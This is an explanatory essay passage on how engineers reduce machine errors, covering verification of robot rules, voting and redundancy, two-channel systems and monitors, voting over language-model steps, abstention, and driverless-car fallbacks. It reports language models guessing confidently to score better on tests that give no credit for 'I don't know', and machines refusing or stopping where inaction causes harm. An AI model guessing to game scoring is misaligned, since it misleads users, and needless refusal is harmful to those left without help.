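De Sanctis and colleagues ran 750 test cases with randomly chosen circumstances, and the enforcer selected the right duty in every one, as judged by the same nine rules it was following. It took 76 milliseconds on average and never more than 104, which is fast enough for this kind of work. The tests verify that the enforcer applies its rules faithfully, but they don't establish whether a good nurse would have done the same.

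Another weakness in the definition of the respectful region, which De Sanctis and colleagues partly acknowledge, is that it assumes the rules are complete. If a rule is missing, the robot may be in the disregarding region, but the enforcer will return the same result as when everything is fine, namely that no rule applies. For example, a sidewalk robot with no rule about ramps would appear respectful while blocking one.

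### When people disagree about what is right

A complete set of rules needs an answer for every case, but in some cases people disagree about the right one. The standard examples are trolley problems, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. A model checker can't verify a machine's choice if nobody can say which choice is correct. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics*, accept this but think much can still be verified. One can prove that a machine always picks the least bad option under the ethical theory its makers chose, and one can test it on cases where people agree. They checked, for example, that a pilotless aircraft making an emergency landing would use a public road only if it had no empty field to land in. Most errors that hurt people are closer to this case than to a trolley problem.

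Kolker and colleagues address moral uncertainty by letting a machine plan with several moral theories at once. Their example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla without permission. In the simplest version, Hal has a 16% chance of surviving if he waits for a delivery. If he takes the insulin, his chance rises to 75%, but Carla has a 25% chance of dying. If each death counts as −10, waiting has an expected value of −8.4 and stealing has one of −5. Hal should therefore steal under a theory that adds up harms, but wait under one that forbids all theft.

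The people responsible for the machine can rank the theories, or leave them equal if they are unsure. In a more detailed version, the planner chose theft when Hal's and Carla's survival had equal rank, and waiting when Carla's came first. The planner also gives each plan a "non-acceptability" score, which is roughly the chance that somebody could fairly complain after the outcome that another plan was foreseeably better, though complaints from several theories can add up. With the two lives ranked equally, theft scored 0.109. Adding an equally ranked ban on stealing raised the score to 0.237 without changing the decision. When the researchers replaced the ban with a rule that allows theft with compensation, the score fell to 0.147, and Hal left as much money as he could.

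I find the scores more useful than the decisions because they show how much of an objection remains after the machine has chosen, which a single total would hide. But the decision still depends on a ranking somebody has to supply, and people who disagree about theft will rank it differently. Kolker and colleagues recommend the method for small problems because they expect computing time to grow exponentially as problems get larger. This example had only 286 combinations of situation and time.

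### Proving compliance with a bad rule

When people disagree about priorities, Dennis and Fisher show that it isn't enough to write them down and have everyone concerned approve them. Their example is a smart home that would not evacuate during a fire. Its developers had used the principle of double effect, from Catholic theology, which permits an action with a bad side effect if the good outweighs the bad, but not if the bad effect is the *means* to the good one. They assigned a value of −1 to the lights being on, because lights use electricity, and +10 to people being safe.

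The fire broke out in the dark, and people needed the lights to find their way out. Having the lights on was classed as a bad effect because it used electricity, but it was also the means to the good effect of saving everyone. The principle forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one, so it ruled out turning on the lights, and the house complied. Each value looks harmless, and most people would have approved the list without noticing the problem. The developers couldn't agree on a repair at first, but they now lean towards treating the electricity use as a later consequence of the lights being on, so that it no longer counts as a means. This repair keeps the values the same and changes only the description of how the effects are related.

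The rehabilitation robot has a rule with a similar weakness. It applies when a patient in a training session is not exercising:

| The patient's situation | What the robot must do |
|---|---|
| Has done all the repetitions | Show the next exercise after a minute |
| Has done too few | Encourage the patient |
| Has done too few, despite encouragement | Ask on the screen what the patient wants |
| Has done too few, despite encouragement, and has a physical problem from the exercises | Suspend the session and alert a nurse |

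The exceptions apply in order, so the robot considers physical problems only after the patient has fallen short and the robot has already offered encouragement. A patient who finishes every repetition but hurts a shoulder on the last one gets the next exercise a minute later. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid needless interruptions and say that the robot's ordinary software should handle severe problems. That may work, but the enforcer can override the ordinary software's plans, and a test based on these rules would mark giving the next exercise as correct.

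Four experts reviewed the rules before the tests. All were academics in computing-related fields who had published on such rules, and their comments led to improvements, including one new rule. A physiotherapist might well have noticed the shoulder, and written rules make that kind of review possible because anyone can read the table.

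## Can redundancy and voting remove the remaining errors?

Engineers will miss some faults however carefully they check a machine and its rules. They can still give the same job to several components, so that when one errs, the others outvote or override it. This works extremely well if the components err independently, but much less well if they tend to err together.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

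In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how much voting can reduce errors. In the simplest scheme, three copies of a machine receive the same input, and a voter passes on whichever answer at least two of them give. If each copy is wrong with probability η and the copies err independently, the chance that at least two are wrong is 3η² − 2η³. For copies that err once in 100 uses, that is about 3 in 10,000.

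The voter can err as well. If it reports the wrong result with probability ε, the chance of a wrong output is

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

With a voter that errs once in 1,000 votes, the output is wrong about 1.3 times in 1,000. Adding another voter after three such groups would lower this to about 1.005 in 1,000. More layers hardly help, because the last voter still errs once in 1,000 votes. If voters err more than once in six votes, each extra layer makes the output worse, until it is no better than a coin toss.

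Von Neumann got below this limit by replacing each wire with a bundle of wires, so that the output no longer depends on any single component. A bundle counts as "yes" if at least 93% of its wires carry a signal and as "no" if at most 7% do, and anything in between is a malfunction. With components that fail once in 200 operations, bundles of 1,000 wires malfunction about 3 times in 100, while bundles of 10,000 malfunction only 2 or 3 times in 10 billion. The probability of malfunction keeps falling as the bundles grow, but no finite bundle brings it to zero. The method also required far too much hardware to be practical. Von Neumann estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would have needed bundles of 14,000 wires to average eight hours between errors.

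All of this assumes that components fail independently. Engineers can come close to that for physical breakdowns, for instance by giving each computer its own casing and power supply, but these measures don't protect against a design fault. If a delivery robot's three computers all use the same wrong map, all three will vote to wait on the ramp, so voting won't catch the error.

### Programs that failed together

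To protect against design faults, engineers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write different programs from the same specification and the programs vote. They hoped that teams working separately would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson reported a large test of this idea in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

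Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. Shared failures actually occurred on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one of the Californian programs failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same test.

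The students made the same mistakes without copying each other. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, covered one arrangement of the points but forgot another. About half of the faults the researchers found involved two or more programs.

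*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes the usual explanation for why separately written programs fail together, which is that some inputs are harder than others for everybody. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each of two programs fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and never on the easy ones. Each program then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on 1 input in a million. But if their failures are independent only within the hard inputs, both fail on a hundredth of those, which is 1 input in 10,000 overall. Assuming independence across all inputs therefore understates joint failures by a factor of 100.

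In this example the pair is still ten times better than either program alone. Knight and Leveson conclude that the approach may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that it is useless. Their evidence comes from one problem and short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. Airbus has used different programs side by side in some of its flight controls for decades, apparently without a critical failure in those systems. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) point out in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* that this record could have another cause, since each program may have been good enough that the other rarely had to compensate for it.

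Testing can't settle whether a particular set of programs is independent enough for an aircraft. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, two of them would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If joint failures actually happened once in 10 million hours, testers could run the programs for 100 years and would probably never see one. They might then assume independence and rate the system about 300 times more reliable than it is.

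Cost used to be the other obstacle, because three versions cost about three times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so cheap to write that people have started experimenting with many programs written from one specification. But programs written by the same model could easily contain the same mistakes, as the students' programs did, so anyone who relies on them should first count how often they fail together.

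### A complex channel and a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply two small probabilities without assuming that two programs fail independently. They pair two very different systems, called channels, each of which can do the critical job alone. Their work grew out of the assessment of the Sizewell B reactor, which has two protection systems that can each shut it down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many to plausibly claim it has no faults, and assessors asked only that it fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. The secondary system does much less, doesn't depend on software, and is simple enough that someone might claim, with some probability, that its design is perfect.

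Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be A's probability of failure on demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. The argument has four steps:

1. The system fails on a demand only if both channels fail on it.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect.
3. So the chance of a system failure is at most the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
4. For given values of p_A and p_B, whether B is imperfect tells us nothing about whether A will fail on this demand, so the two probabilities multiply:

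P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

Step 4 works because it is about whether B contains a fault, not whether B fails on a particular demand. If B fails on a demand, that is evidence that the demand is hard, which makes A more likely to fail on it too. But a fault in B is present whichever demand comes up. This simplification makes the bound pessimistic, because it allows for an imperfect B that fails every time A does.

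Suppose p_A is 0.001 and p_B is 0.01. (The second figure is an illustration, not an assessment of Sizewell B.) The system then fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000. To show this with 99% confidence by testing the whole system, engineers would need about 460,000 demands without a failure.

Something could still defeat both channels at once, such as a broken sensor that they share or a misunderstanding about when the reactor needs to shut down. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for such common causes:

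P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, which doubles the bound in the example to about 2 in 100,000. C also limits what better channels can achieve. If engineers made A ten times more reliable and B ten times less likely to be imperfect, the product would fall by a factor of 100, but the total would fall by only about half. British nuclear regulators recommend claiming no figure below 1 in 100,000 for common causes, however good the evidence looks.

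Assessors also don't know p_A and p_B exactly, and their doubts about the two may be connected. If A fails a test, an assessor may doubt that anybody understood the requirements, and so trust B less too. Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo later handled this by multiplying the claimed bounds on p_A and p_B and adding the doubts. An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that p_B is, can be 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 100 million demands, however the doubts are connected.

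Justifying a figure for p_B is harder, because a long run without failures barely distinguishes a perfect channel from one that almost never fails. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by asking only whether B is "quasi-perfect", meaning that its probability of failure on demand is below some tiny limit δ. If p_B now stands for the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes δ(1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B. With δ at one in a million and common causes left out, the bound in the example rises from 10 to about 11 in a million. That seems a small increase to accept for a claim that failure-free testing can more easily support.

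### Monitors and false alarms

An aircraft has to keep flying, so it cannot be made safe by shutting it down as a reactor can. Engineers can instead add a runtime monitor, a simple component that watches the complex system and raises an alarm or steps in when a limit is about to be broken. Littlewood and Rushby extend their argument to this arrangement, counting failures per hour instead of per demand. If the complex system fails once in 10,000 hours and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the monitor misses an unsafe failure at most once in 10 million hours, excluding failures caused by shared parts.

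But the monitor has to check the right thing. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps between the tanks, and both had known faults. The aircraft's logic gave control to the "healthiest" computer, but a fault kept that computer's commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device detected the low fuel level, but the warning system used its signal only if both computers had failed. The crew declared an emergency and landed in Amsterdam.

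Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier. They recommend taking a monitor's limits from the safety case instead of from the requirements for individual components, because the mistake is often in those requirements.

The A340's fuel warning was probably ignored to prevent false alarms, which can also be dangerous. In May 1997 the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had registered the aircraft rolling faster than 40 degrees per second. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor's designers had considered such a rate physically implausible, so the monitor treated the data as faulty and reset the system that carried them. The monitor had worked as specified, so even one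 that was certain to be perfect would have blanked the displays.

False alarms are hard to make rare enough, because emergencies seldom happen but a monitor can raise a false alarm every time it checks. Suppose a driverless car's monitor checks for danger ten times a second and brakes wrongly once in a million checks. The car will then brake wrongly about once every 28 hours, and a fleet of 3,000 cars on the road will do so more than 100 times an hour. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that when a false alarm does serious harm, engineers may need to show that the monitor has no more than a one-in-a-million chance of containing an imperfection that causes one. A much weaker claim is enough if the alarm only turns on a warning light and leaves the decision to the pilots.

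### A million steps without an error

Voting has also allowed a fairly unreliable AI model to complete a very long task perfectly. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The disks start on one of three pegs, stacked by size, and the player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves, and the system got every one right. In earlier experiments, leading models that had to produce the whole solution in one go did well with up to five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

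The researchers asked the model for only one move per call. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position, which the system put into the next prompt. For each move, the system sampled replies until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

The researchers discarded any reply that broke the required format or ran past 750 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. About one in 1,000 short replies was wrong, compared with about one in ten replies of more than about 700 tokens, often because the model's reasoning had become confused and repetitive. The researchers had first used a program to repair badly formatted replies, but discarding them worked better because a format mistake was often a sign that the reasoning was wrong too.

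The chance of a flawless run follows from a short calculation. Suppose each reply is right with probability p, independently of the others, and make the pessimistic assumption that all wrong replies agree with each other. Voting stops when one side leads by k. If the right answer wins after j wrong votes, it has k + j votes, and any particular sequence of this kind has probability p^(k+j) × (1 − p)^j. Now swap every right vote in the sequence for a wrong one and the other way round. The wrong answer wins this new sequence, which has probability (1 − p)^(k+j) × p^j. The first probability is (p/(1 − p))^k times the second, whatever j is. So these are the odds that the right answer wins, and the chance of getting one step right is

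1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

A run of s steps is flawless only if every step is right, which has probability

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

For a model that errs once in 1,000 steps, the 20-disk puzzle gives these results:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a flawless run |
|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶ |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 99.9% |
| 4 | 99.9999% |

Requiring a lead of three votes takes slightly more than three replies per step on average, because the first three replies nearly always agree. Raising the required lead by one vote allows a run about 1,000 times as long with the same chance of success. Even a model that gets one step in ten wrong would have a 98% chance of finishing the puzzle if the system required a lead of eight.

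This depends on voting on each step separately. If each call covered 10,000 moves, a reply would count as right only if all of them were right, which would almost never happen. By Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, the run would then cost more than 10,000 times as much.

### When the wrong answer can win

The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. They accept that a short conventional program could solve the puzzle, but say they wanted to test how reliably a model can follow instructions over a very long task. They also tried a version in which the model broke a problem into parts by itself. With enough voting, it solved all the multiplications of two five-digit numbers in the test and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. These results are encouraging, but the multiplications take far fewer than a million steps.

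Each move in the puzzle also had exactly one right answer, which the system could recognise by comparing replies character for character. An agent that books a trip has many acceptable ways to proceed, so two good replies may not match. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a language model to decide which replies mean the same thing. But that model would sometimes be wrong too, and its errors could limit the whole system's reliability, as an unreliable voter did in von Neumann's simplest scheme.

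The formula also assumes that every step is about equally hard. When the researchers ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 steps, it never got the same step wrong both times. But in the full run, replies to the same step were wrong together more often than they would be if errors were independent, particularly before the system discarded suspicious replies. Step 10,241 needed 18 rounds of voting. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but in some replies the model read one of the lists backwards and moved disk 13 onto the much smaller disk 2. Some of these replies put disk 13 at one end of the list and some at the other, so the system counted them as two different answers. If they had all written it the same way, their votes would have gone to a single wrong answer.

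If a model is wrong more than half the time on some step and its wrong replies agree, voting makes the result worse. Suppose a delivery robot's vision network fails to recognise a particular snow-covered ramp in 80% of pictures. If the robot keeps taking pictures until one answer leads by three votes, it will miss the ramp 98.5% of the time. Hägele and colleagues found a similar limit when they averaged a model's answers.

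A single flawless run doesn't show that the next one is 99.9% likely to succeed. By the rule of three, a million correct steps show with 95% confidence only that the error rate after voting is below about 3 per million steps. A system with that error rate would complete only one run in 20 without a mistake. The vote counts from individual steps are better evidence, because the number of undecided steps fell exponentially from round to round, as the theory predicts. Better models would need less voting. If GPT-4.1 mini errs once in 1,000 steps, voting until one answer leads by two votes would give it a 35% chance of a flawless run. A model that errs once in a million steps would have the same chance without any voting.

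For the puzzle, a few lines of conventional code could check whether a proposed move puts a larger disk on a smaller one. This check would take even less computation than more votes, and it would have rejected all of the wrong replies that moved disk 13. The arrangement is again Littlewood and Rushby's, with a model as the complex channel and a check simple enough to be perfect. The check wouldn't catch a legal move that departs from the strategy, but voting could still correct most of those. Engineers can write similar checks for an AI agent's actions when a rule is easy to state, such as a spending limit or a list of computers it may contact.

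## Can a machine avoid errors by declining to act?

When a check rejects an AI agent's action, or a vote never reaches a decision, the machine can still do nothing. Declining to answer or act when it is not sure enough is called abstention. Under certain assumptions, a machine that abstains whenever it is in doubt never gives a wrong answer. This is very useful if doing nothing is harmless, as it often is for a program that answers questions, but much less useful for a car in traffic.

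### Answering only when every rule agrees

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies programs that learn to sort cases into two classes and may decline to classify some. **Coverage** is the share of cases the program answers, and **risk** is the share of those answers that are wrong. With 80% coverage and 5% risk, a program given 1,000 cases answers 800 and gets 40 wrong.

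A program can bring its risk of error to exactly zero by declining to answer some cases. It starts with a list of candidate rules, one of which is true, and discards every rule that conflicts with its training examples. It then answers a new case only if all the remaining rules give the same answer. The true rule is always among them, so any answer they all give is correct.

Suppose a delivery robot has to learn how wide a gap it can pass through. The candidate rules are minimum widths, one for each whole centimetre from 51 to 150. Its makers have shown it that a 70 cm gap is too narrow and a 110 cm gap is wide enough, which leaves the minimums from 71 to 110. The true minimum is 100, and the robot meets every width from 51 to 150 equally often. It could guess a minimum of 90 and refuse to judge gaps close to that:

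| Widths it refuses to judge | Coverage | Wrong answers per 100 gaps | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10 | 10% |
| 85–94 cm | 90% | 5 | 5.6% |
| 80–99 cm | 80% | 0 | 0% |
| 71–109 cm | 61% | 0 | 0% |

At 80% coverage the robot avoids errors only by luck, because if the true minimum were 110 cm, it would get 10 of its 80 answers wrong. At 61% it refuses every width on which the remaining rules disagree, so it cannot be wrong as long as one of those rules is true. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no other strategy with this guarantee can answer more cases. To answer more with the same guarantee, the robot needs better examples. If it learns that 98 cm is too narrow and 103 cm is wide enough, it has to refuse only four widths.

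They also calculated how much coverage to expect. With m training examples, drawn at random from the same source as the new cases, and a list of N rules, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

coverage ≥ 1 − (N × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

For 10 rules and 100 examples, coverage is at least 90% with 95% confidence. A list of 1,000 rules needs almost 7,000 examples for the same guarantee. With infinitely many rules, there may be no coverage, as El-Yaniv and Wiener show for rules that separate two classes with a straight line. They place the cases along two curves that bulge towards each other, so some line can always separate a new case from its neighbours. The program then has to refuse every new case, however many examples it has been trained on. They get useful coverage for other arrangements, such as bell-shaped clusters.

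Like a formal proof, the zero-error guarantee depends on an accurate description of the world. It assumes that the training examples contain no mistakes and that the true rule is on the list. If somebody wrongly labels a 105 cm gap as too narrow, the robot discards the true minimum and confidently rejects gaps of 100 to 105 cm. If snow makes a 120 cm gap impassable, no rule about width alone is true, so all the remaining rules can agree on a wrong answer.

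### Why language models guess

A language model that answered every question with "I don't know" would make no errors either. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a slightly more useful model that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and declines everything else. So hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, are avoidable in principle. The paper attributes their persistence to how developers train and score models.

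Models first learn to imitate a huge body of text, which works badly for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to answer at least 20% of birthday questions falsely after this stage, even if the text contains no mistakes. The share of facts that appear only once is a good estimate of how often the model will be asked about facts it has never seen.

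Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A blind guess at a birthday therefore has an expected score of 1/365, compared with zero for declining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They also asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

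Their remedy is to tell the model how sure it has to be. The instructions would set a confidence level t, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 80% sure would expect to lose a point by answering, so it should decline.

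Test scores are probably not the only cause of hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that developers also train models on human ratings, and raters often prefer a confident answer to a hesitant one. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises another explanation, a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. The proof counts any mismatch with the correct answer as a hallucination, which would seem to include "I don't know" whenever a correct answer exists, while Kalai and colleagues don't count "I don't know" as an error. The two results are therefore compatible, and whether zero error is possible depends on whether declining to answer counts as an error.

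### How often leading models guess in late 2026

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they do not know the answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the firm's test, which originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The firm defines a model's hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and declined questions.

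The rates vary widely between models. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's strongest public model had become more capable overall and more likely to guess.

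A high rate doesn't mean that a model is usually wrong, because the rate leaves out everything the model gets right. The firm's leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, has Claude Fable 5.2 in first place with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, which implies a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. The same arithmetic for the two Gemini models shows the trade between coverage and risk:

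| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Risk (wrong share of full answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 13% |

Fable is the best of the three if a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns. If a wrong answer costs nine points, the scores become roughly 30 for Argon, 15 for Carbon and −30 for Fable, so the order reverses. A student revising for a quiz might sensibly choose Fable, while a pharmacist checking doses might prefer Argon and look up the other half. (A model that knew about the penalty might also decline more often.)

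Scoring has begun to change. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its main index in October, it gave factual accuracy a weight of 10% and not hallucinating a weight of 5%. Better incentives can only remove errors that a model has some sign of. If nothing in a model signals that a date is wrong, the model will give that date under any scoring rule. But models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty, so better incentives could still reduce errors.

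### When stopping isn't safe

When El-Yaniv and Wiener's program declines a case, nothing happens, but a moving car can only choose a different action, such as braking or pulling over, and that action can also be an error. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state an automated car should reach when it cannot continue its trip.

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. According to an investigation Cruise commissioned, the software misclassified the crash as a side impact. The car was supposed to move out of traffic after a side impact, so it pulled over, dragging the woman about 20 feet underneath it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and in November Cruise recalled 950 cars to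 change how they respond to collisions.

The car injured her further by carrying out its safety procedure. It should have stayed where it was, but a rule to stay still after every impact would also leave a car standing on a railway crossing because of a scraped bumper. The car has to identify what has just happened to choose the right fallback, and it may need the fallback because it has failed to do so.

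On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote assistant for confirmation. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but that requests piled up faster than its staff could answer them. Some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service that evening.

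Asking for help is a sensible form of abstention as long as the cars don't all need it at once. Suppose 20 assistants each answer one request a minute, or 1,200 an hour in total. If a thousand cars each ask once every two hours, they send 500 requests an hour, which the assistants can easily handle. If a power cut makes each car ask six times an hour, they send 6,000, and the backlog grows by 4,800 an hour. The waiting cars then block the streets, even though each request may be reasonable.

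A stopped car can also hold up an ambulance. San Francisco's fire department reported that two stationary Cruise cars did so in August 2023, and that the patient later died. Cruise disputed this, saying one of its cars had soon moved on and the ambulance had room to pass. Whichever account is right, a car that stops because it is unsure protects the people in front of it but can delay those behind it.

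### The trade between false alarms and misses

Cars have to make this choice constantly. Suppose a fleet comes across 10,000 shapes in the road that its cameras can't identify with certainty. A hundred are people and 9,900 are bags, shadows and other harmless things. The software gives each shape a score for how much it resembles a person, and the car brakes if the score is above a threshold:

| Threshold | People missed | Needless stops |
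|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 50 |
| Medium | 2 | 300 |
| Low | 1 | 1,300 |
| None (brake for everything) | 0 | 9,900 |

With these cameras, the fleet can guarantee that it stops for every person only if it also brakes for every bag. But each needless stop may cause a rear-end collision, and false alarms also limit how sensitive engineers can make the monitors that guard complex systems.

Choosing a threshold implies a judgment about how bad it is to miss a person compared with stopping needlessly. Moving from the high threshold to the medium one prevents eight misses but adds 250 stops, or about 31 stops per miss prevented. Moving from medium to low would prevent one more miss but add 1,000 stops. A company that chooses the medium threshold is therefore acting as if missing a person were at least as bad as 31 needless stops but no worse than 1,000, even if nobody at the company ever discussed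 it.

Bontempi (2025), in *Ethics2vec*, turns this into a formula for working out the valuation from a machine's behaviour:

cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss = slope × (number of people / number of harmless objects)

The slope is the rate at which the share of people detected rises with the share of harmless objects that trigger the brakes, at the chosen threshold. In a simulation of 20 agents with different built-in penalties for errors, Bontempi recovered the ratios from the agents' decisions alone. An outsider could in principle do the same for a real car, given enough records of what it did and what it should have done.

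The formula also shows why a threshold that is acceptable in one place may not be in another. Bontempi imagines a car trained in the deserts of Arizona and then driven in the centre of Naples. If 1,000 of the 10,000 unclear shapes are people, lowering the threshold from medium to low prevents ten misses for 909 extra stops, or about 91 stops each. A company that runs the same software in Naples, with the threshold still at medium, is acting as if missing a person were no worse than making 91 needless stops.

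Bontempi assumes that the threshold is best for some set of costs and that people who accept the car endorse those costs. Both assumptions are doubtful. An engineer may have kept a default value, in which case the implied cost ratio describes the car's behavior but not anyone's beliefs. And passengers may accept the car, but pedestrians bear the risk that it fails to see them. Still, a company that learns what its threshold implies and keeps it anyway can no longer call the choice purely technical. The company could also make the car drive more slowly, giving it more time to look before it must decide, so that it misses fewer people without braking for more bags.

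### Is a wrongful refusal an error?

A refusal is an error whenever the stated standard required the machine to act. Answering "I don't know" in a quiz is rarely an error. For a reactor's protection system, however, failing to act when needed is the error engineers most want to prevent, and caution about false alarms would not excuse it. Many cases depend on time. A car can pause for two seconds at a traffic light that has lost power without doing anything wrong, but if it is still there after ten minutes, it has made an error by almost any standard of driving.

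Many philosophers hold that letting harm happen is less bad than causing it. This is some defence for a machine that stays out of the way, but not for one that is in the way. A car standing in an intersection is an obstacle that somebody put there. So is a delivery robot that stops in a curb ramp because a person is near, even though it is declining to act.

A claim of zero error means little unless we also know what share of cases the machine decides and what happens to the rest. Suppose a program reads every medical scan and gets 1% wrong. A more cautious version passes 40% of the scans to doctors, who misread 5% of those, and makes no errors on the scans it reads itself. With the cautious version, 2% of patients get a wrong result, twice as many as with the original.
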